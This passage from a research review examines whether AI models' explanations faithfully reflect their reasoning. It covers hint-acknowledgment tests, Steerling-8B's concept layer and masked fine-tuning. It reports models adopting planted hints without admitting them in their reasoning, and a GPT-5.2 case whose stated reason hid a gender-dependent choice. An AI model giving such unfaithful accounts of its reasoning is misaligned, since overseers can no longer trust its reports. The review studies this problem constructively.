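Qwen improved with each increase in size, but Gemma improved only from 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other three families show no clear trend, and their developers haven't published the models' sizes. Mayne and colleagues conclude that size matters up to a modest level of capability, which is consistent with the flip rates.

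They also counted explanations so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. The rate fell from 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model to 7.4% for the largest, and ranged from 5.8% to 8.8% for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models they report. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation was that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. But when the sexes were reversed, it made the car swerve and kill the four men.

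To test whether a high score reflects information specific to the model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. Scores fell in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points (GPT-5's fell from 35.9% to 31.7%). Models' explanations do seem to contain some information about themselves that other models' explanations lack, but another model could supply most of the predictive value. A larger model might therefore score higher partly because it is better at explaining how a sensible model would answer.

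The score also depends on the observers. The explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker observers by about 11 to 12 points and that of the two stronger ones by about 5. The overall score is an average, and on moral dilemmas the 12-billion-weight Gemma's explanations made the observers' guesses worse, with a score of −30%.

### Does the reasoning admit to using a hint?

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models that write out their reasoning before answering, so the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key, pointed to wrong answers. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge model checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

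The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and Young found no strong relation between rate and model size. A linear fit of the rates against the logarithm of the number of weights accounted for only 7% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.07$). QwQ and OLMo, which both have 32 billion weights, differed by 24.7 percentage points.

This result depends on how size is measured. Many of the models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token, and Young counted only the weights in use. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion per token. For the 11 models whose sizes are public, the same calculation with total weights gives an $R^2$ of about 0.55, with larger models acknowledging hints more often. The models come from different companies and differ in age and training, so this isn't good evidence that size is the cause, but "no relation to size"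 is too strong a conclusion from these data.

The rate also depends on the judge. Young also tried a combination of keyword rules and three other judge models, which raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The study's closest comparison of size alone is between the two OLMo models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. From the smaller model to the larger, the rate rises from 56.9% to 81.0% with the main judge but falls from 80.2% to 71.9% with the alternative.

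Mayne and colleagues argue that tests like this will stop working as models improve, because the hints will no longer sway better models. That would make the accuracy of explanations harder to measure, even if it stayed the same. In Young's experiments, hints still worked between 20% and 45% of the time, depending on the model.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What counts as accurate | Number of weights | Effect of size |
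| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedro and Chlebus | The heatmap overlaps with a marked region | 7 to 303 million | No consistent effect |
| Siegel and colleagues | The explanation mentions the words that mattered | 0.5 to 72 billion | Larger is better |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's edit flips its own answer | 1 to 72 billion | Larger is better, mostly up to about 8 billion |
| Mayne and colleagues | The explanation helps predict other answers | 0.6 to 32 billion, and undisclosed | Larger is better at first, then mixed |
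| Young | The reasoning acknowledges a hint | 7 to 685 billion | Weak or positive, depending on the count |

The studies' results differ partly because they tested different ranges of model sizes. The three studies with clear gains include language models with 1.5 billion weights or fewer, which are bad at many things. Young's smallest model has 7 billion weights, which is roughly where the gains start to shrink in two of the other studies.

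Comparing models within a family also removes some of the training differences present in Young's comparison across nine families. Mayne and colleagues cite Matton and colleagues as finding that faithfulness falls as models get bigger, but Matton's study covered only three models, from two companies that don't publish their models' sizes.

The measures could also disagree about a single model. A model might mention every inserted adjective that changed its answer but omit that it relied on a professor's opinion, because it has learned to present its answers as its own work. Young found that models acknowledged hints of that kind 53.9% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a leaked answer key.

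None of the studies shows that explanations generally get worse as models get bigger. For language models, the evidence suggests that explanations improve up to about 8 billion weights, at least on ordinary questions. There is little evidence for larger models, and none of it covers the strongest models of late 2026. None of the four language-model studies scored attributions, and there is also little evidence about models designed to be explainable, such as those in Guide Labs' scaling experiments.

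A decisive study would train one family of models at many sizes, with the same data and method. It would plant a cue in the training data, as Zhou and colleagues did with watermarks, then change the cue to check that every model relies on it about equally. Otherwise a large model might mention the cue less often because it relies less on the cue. The questions, prompts, explanation length and judge would stay the same, and the researchers would compare only questions on which the cue changed every model's answer.

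Some of the cues should be embarrassing, such as a candidate's gender, so that a plausible explanation would differ from a faithful one. The researchers should also score explanations written by another model, to see how much of the accuracy comes from self-knowledge. Training such a family of models up to hundreds of billions of weights would be very expensive. Fine-tuning the cue into an existing open family would be cheaper, although its members may already differ in more than size.

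## Can a model be trained so that its explanations can be checked?

Fine-tuning can affect whether a removal test on a language model is meaningful, even when the number of weights stays the same. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned two versions of the language model RoBERTa to classify texts. One version was trained only on complete texts, and when every word was hidden, it did worse than always guessing the most common label. The other was also trained on texts with random words hidden. When every word was hidden, it did about as well as that guess, which is the best a model can do with no information.

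*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations are hard to check because of how developers train models, not because of how large the models are. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it doesn't push a model to respond sensibly to a missing word or to keep separate ideas in separate places. Attribution methods usually assume that the model does both. The team, at the company Guide Labs, changed the training to reward these properties and built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights.

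### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the attribution predicts what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal values. If $\hat\Delta$ is the change in the output that the attribution implies and $\Delta$ is the change that a tester then observes, agreement requires

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

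for a stated tolerance $\xi$ and a stated family of changes. *Validity* means that the developers trained the model on changes of that kind, so that it doesn't meet an out-of-distribution input during the test.

An attribution can meet either condition without the other. Occlusion with black patches predicts the effect of each black patch perfectly, by definition, but most image networks weren't trained on images with black patches. If developers train the two-sensor alarm on inputs with missing sensors, the test becomes valid, but Integrated Gradients still gives each sensor 0.5, even though the score doesn't fall when one sensor is missing.

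The conditions don't specify which changes matter, so an attribution can still match the effect of removing single features but not pairs. They do require developers to choose the changes before training.

### How Steerling-8B works

Most language models learn to predict the next token from text with no gaps, so they never learn to handle a missing word. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. Its training text has a random share of the tokens replaced by a mask token, and the model learns to restore them from the others. It generates text by starting with a block of 64 masks and filling them in. Because the model is trained on masked text, replacing a word with a mask is a valid way to test an explanation.

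The second change is a concept layer between the last ordinary layer and the output. The ordinary layers produce a list of numbers, $h$, and the concept layer splits it up:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each $K_i$ is a direction that represents one of 33,732 named concepts, and $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how active that concept is. The model also learns about 100,000 directions $U_j$ without labels, with activities $u_j$. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token.

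The team used other language models to tag a sample of texts, then grouped the tags into concepts to supply the names. It also trained an annotator to label about 11 billion passages. Training penalises Steerling-8B when its active concepts don't match a passage's labels, and when its unnamed concepts repeat information already in the named ones.

The output step is linear, so each token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is an exact sum of contributions. Suppose the model is writing a medical note, and we want to explain the logit of "warfarin". With invented numbers:

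| Part | Activity | Effect on the logit at full activity | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood-thinning drugs (named) | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Clinical tone (named) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concept 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Unnamed concept 2 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |
| Logit | | | 5.5 |

If someone lowers the activity of "blood-thinning drugs" from 0.9 to 0.4 and holds the rest fixed, the table predicts that the logit will fall by 2, to 3.5. For edits like this one, the table's prediction matches the model's actual logit exactly.

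The sum alone proves very little. Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the parts would add up to 5.5 in any model, even if every $K_i$ were a random direction. The explanation is good only if $\varepsilon$ is small and the names are right. The model's preference for a word also depends on the logits of other words. If "blood-thinning drugs" adds 3.4 to the logit of "heparin", another blood thinner, it contributes only 0.2 to the model's preference for "warfarin" over "heparin".

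Training a model on one kind of change doesn't make other kinds valid, as the team found with *steering*. They steer the model by adding a concept's direction to the values in several of the earlier layers, where the exact sum doesn't apply, and check whether the model writes about that concept. Late in the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered. The researchers concluded that the model had never met such changes in training, so they added four short phases of practice. The quality of the steered text scored 1.139 out of 2 in runs with these phases and 0.989 in runs without them, while the presence of the concept scored 1.244 with them and 1.208 without.

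### Does the method survive scaling?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. They used four compute budgets for each family and trained four to six model sizes at each budget.

Adding the concept layer made predictions slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow over this range. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much compute lowered the prediction error of next-token models by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models the figures were 11% and 15%. The concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so it handicaps small models more than large ones. The faster improvement therefore doesn't mean that models with concepts will eventually overtake the others.

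All four of the team's interpretability measures improved with compute, for both kinds of model. They also used the small diffusion models to predict the scores of Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Predicted | Steerling-8B | After instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in detecting named concepts (low is good) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (low is good) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
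| Share of the logit from concepts (high is good) | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes, from 1 to 5 (high is good) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The predictions were fairly close. Steerling-8B did better on overlap than predicted, but a second formula, which treats model size and training data separately, had predicted 0.62. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, then made the overlap worse than at any earlier reported stage.

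A low detection error doesn't by itself show that the model can detect concepts, because the error is averaged over all the named concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. In a held-out test, the annotator assigned about eight concepts to each passage. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability, whatever the text, would have an error of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, provides better evidence. It reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%.

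The share from concepts counts both named and unnamed concepts, so a high share doesn't mean people can read most of the explanation. It also ignores signs. If the named concepts contribute 10, the unnamed ones −9 and the residual 1, the share is 19/20, or 95%, although the residual is half of the final logit of 2. Guide Labs also found that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is more direct evidence that the model relies mainly on its concepts.

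For overall ability, the team compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These are average benchmark scores, with different benchmarks in the two columns:

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
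| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B's base model is within about 10% of the average of the other six models, as the researchers say, but 23% below the best of them. After instruction tuning, it is 26% below the average of the other five. The models also differ in data and tuning, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. An otherwise identical model without that layer would be a much better comparison.

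### What the sum doesn't explain

Suppose a lender's model has a concept called "employment history" whose activity also depends on the applicant's sex. The concept's contribution to the output is still exact, and editing it still has the predicted effect, but a notice that names employment history as the reason for a decision would be misleading. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues call this *concept leakage* and give a similar example, in which "sports" carries hidden information about gender. Their training discourages leakage but can't rule it out.

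To test the names, human annotators saw words typical of passages with a certain label and rated how well various names fitted those words. On 34 concepts, the names from the library averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts. So the names suit the labelled passages, at least for this small sample. The study didn't test whether the directions inside Steerling-8B carry the same meaning. For the last measure in the table of interpretability scores, a language model judges those directions, but only by which tokens a concept promotes. That measure wouldn't reveal whether an applicant's sex made the concept "employment history" more active.

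The layers below the concepts also remain unexplained. They are an ordinary transformer that determines how active each concept is. A doctor can see from the sum that "blood-thinning drugs" raised the score for "warfarin", but not why that concept was active. The researchers say they don't claim to explain every part of the network.

To connect an output to the prompt, the paper uses Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline. The model was trained only on the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word, although the paper describes the path as one that the model was trained on. The points in between are blends of the mask and the word, which training never includes. A user who wants a valid answer about a single word can replace it with a mask and run the model again.

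Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. As the researchers stress, this resemblance doesn't show that the passages caused the output. If thousands of other passages contained the same information, deleting a retrieved one before training might have changed nothing. The researchers define similarity using Steerling-8B's own representations, but the index stores representations from a different model, and a small network translates between the two. When they tested the index by using sampled passages as queries, 96.8% of the passages appeared among their own top ten results. This shows that the search works, but it doesn't show that the translation does.

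### Fine-tuning a model so that removal tests work

Masking can also help at a much smaller scale. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar left half the texts in each training batch complete and hid a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. Accuracy on complete texts didn't fall on any of the 16 datasets, though training sometimes took about twice as many passes through the data.

A statistical test on the model's internal values checked whether the model processed the masked texts as it does normal inputs. Only the version trained with masks passed consistently. This kind of test can detect unusual inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is normal.

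With a model that handles masks, a removal test needs no retraining. The researchers masked the words that an attribution ranked highest, recomputed the attribution, masked some more, and compared the accuracy with that under random masking. These are the average gaps for one set of film reviews:

| Attribution | Extra loss of accuracy compared with random masking |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient times input, with signs | −3.7 points |
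| Gradient | 12.2 points |
| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 31.8 points |
| Masking words one at a time, with signs | 51.6 points |
| Searching for the most damaging order | 56.4 points |

The last method searches for the order that scores best on this test, so it is expected to come first. Methods that give words positive or negative scores also have an advantage, because the test can then remove only the words that favour the model's answer and leave the words against it. This can push accuracy below what the model would achieve with no words. A high score therefore shows that the attribution found words that affect the answer, but the sizes of the gaps between scores are harder to interpret.

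The researchers couldn't measure how much masked training improved the attributions, because the removal test isn't valid on a model trained without masking. They also tested only models that classify text. They suggest that developers could adapt the method to models that write text, or tell such a model that a marker like "[REDACTED]" stands for missing content. Developers would then need to check whether the model treats the marker that way.

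### Networks that output their own reasons

Finding a small sufficient reason for an existing network takes a difficult search. Bassan and colleagues instead train the network to supply one with each prediction. It has a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, each input passes through the network twice, the second time with all the other features replaced. The network learns to minimise

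$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises a label that changes after the replacement, and the third penalises long reasons. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ balance the terms (this $\xi$ is unrelated to the tolerance above). Depending on the kind of sufficient reason, the replacements are a fixed baseline, random values, or the most damaging values that an attack can find within a range.

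On ImageNet, the trained network produced a reason in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while three methods that search for one afterwards took between two and four and a half minutes. Its reasons covered only 0.46% of the picture on average, but the attack changed the label for 19% of the pictures, and the network's accuracy was 4.7 points lower than normal. The results were better on film reviews. With masks as the baseline, the reasons covered 29% of the text and kept the label in 98% of cases, and accuracy fell by less than a point.

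A user can still check a baseline reason by running the model once more, but a reason that survives an attack may not hold for a whole range of values.

A less obvious problem is that a network that learns to select its own evidence can encode the answer in its selection. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied systems in which one network selects features and a second, trained alongside it, predicts the label from those features alone. On handwritten digits, the second network was right 96% of the time from a single pixel. One pixel can't show what a digit looks like. The first network had already recognised the digit, and the position of the pixel it selected encoded the answer. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (2024) also describes this problem, in which accuracy is high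 whether or not the selected features are relevant.

Such systems can also leave out a feature they used to choose the other features. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The first network can use troponin to choose between the two but select only the scan or the X-ray, so troponin never appears in the explanation.

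Bassan and colleagues' method may have the same problem, because their network also learns to select features and to use its own selections. Each explanation consisted of about five of a digit's 784 pixels. When they replaced the other pixels with random values, the label stayed the same 99% of the time. The selected pixels are therefore usually enough for that network, but this might be because it has learned to use them as a code for the label, in which case they wouldn't show which part of the digit it had recognised.

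Jethani and colleagues test whether an explanation's choice of features is a code for the prediction, using a separate network trained on inputs with random features hidden. Because the hidden features don't depend on the content, this network has no code to learn, so it can't identify a digit from a single pixel. Retraining on the selected features, as ROAR does, wouldn't help, because a new network can learn the code too. The random masks used by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid the problem for the same reason.

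### What if the model already exists?

A hospital that has used a text classifier for a year and now wants to check its explanations could only replace it with Steerling-8B, which would not explain the old model. Building a similar model would also be expensive. Steerling-8B's main training run alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours, after the team had labelled more than a trillion tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say developers can apply the same principles during fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees.

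Fine-tuning with masks is much more practical if the hospital has the weights and suitable training data. The resulting classifier would probably be about as accurate, and the hospital could run valid removal tests on it for any attribution method. The method of Bassan and colleagues takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, or more if it includes attacks. It suits a hospital that wants a short reason with every prediction and can accept some loss of accuracy. A hospital that can only send text to another company's model can't use either method itself, but it could ask the company to use one.

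Both methods change the weights, so the hospital would have to test and deploy the new classifier before the new explanations applied to its patients. Those explanations wouldn't cover last year's predictions, because the new classifier might give the same labels for different reasons. For those cases, the hospital would still have to test explanations of the old classifier.
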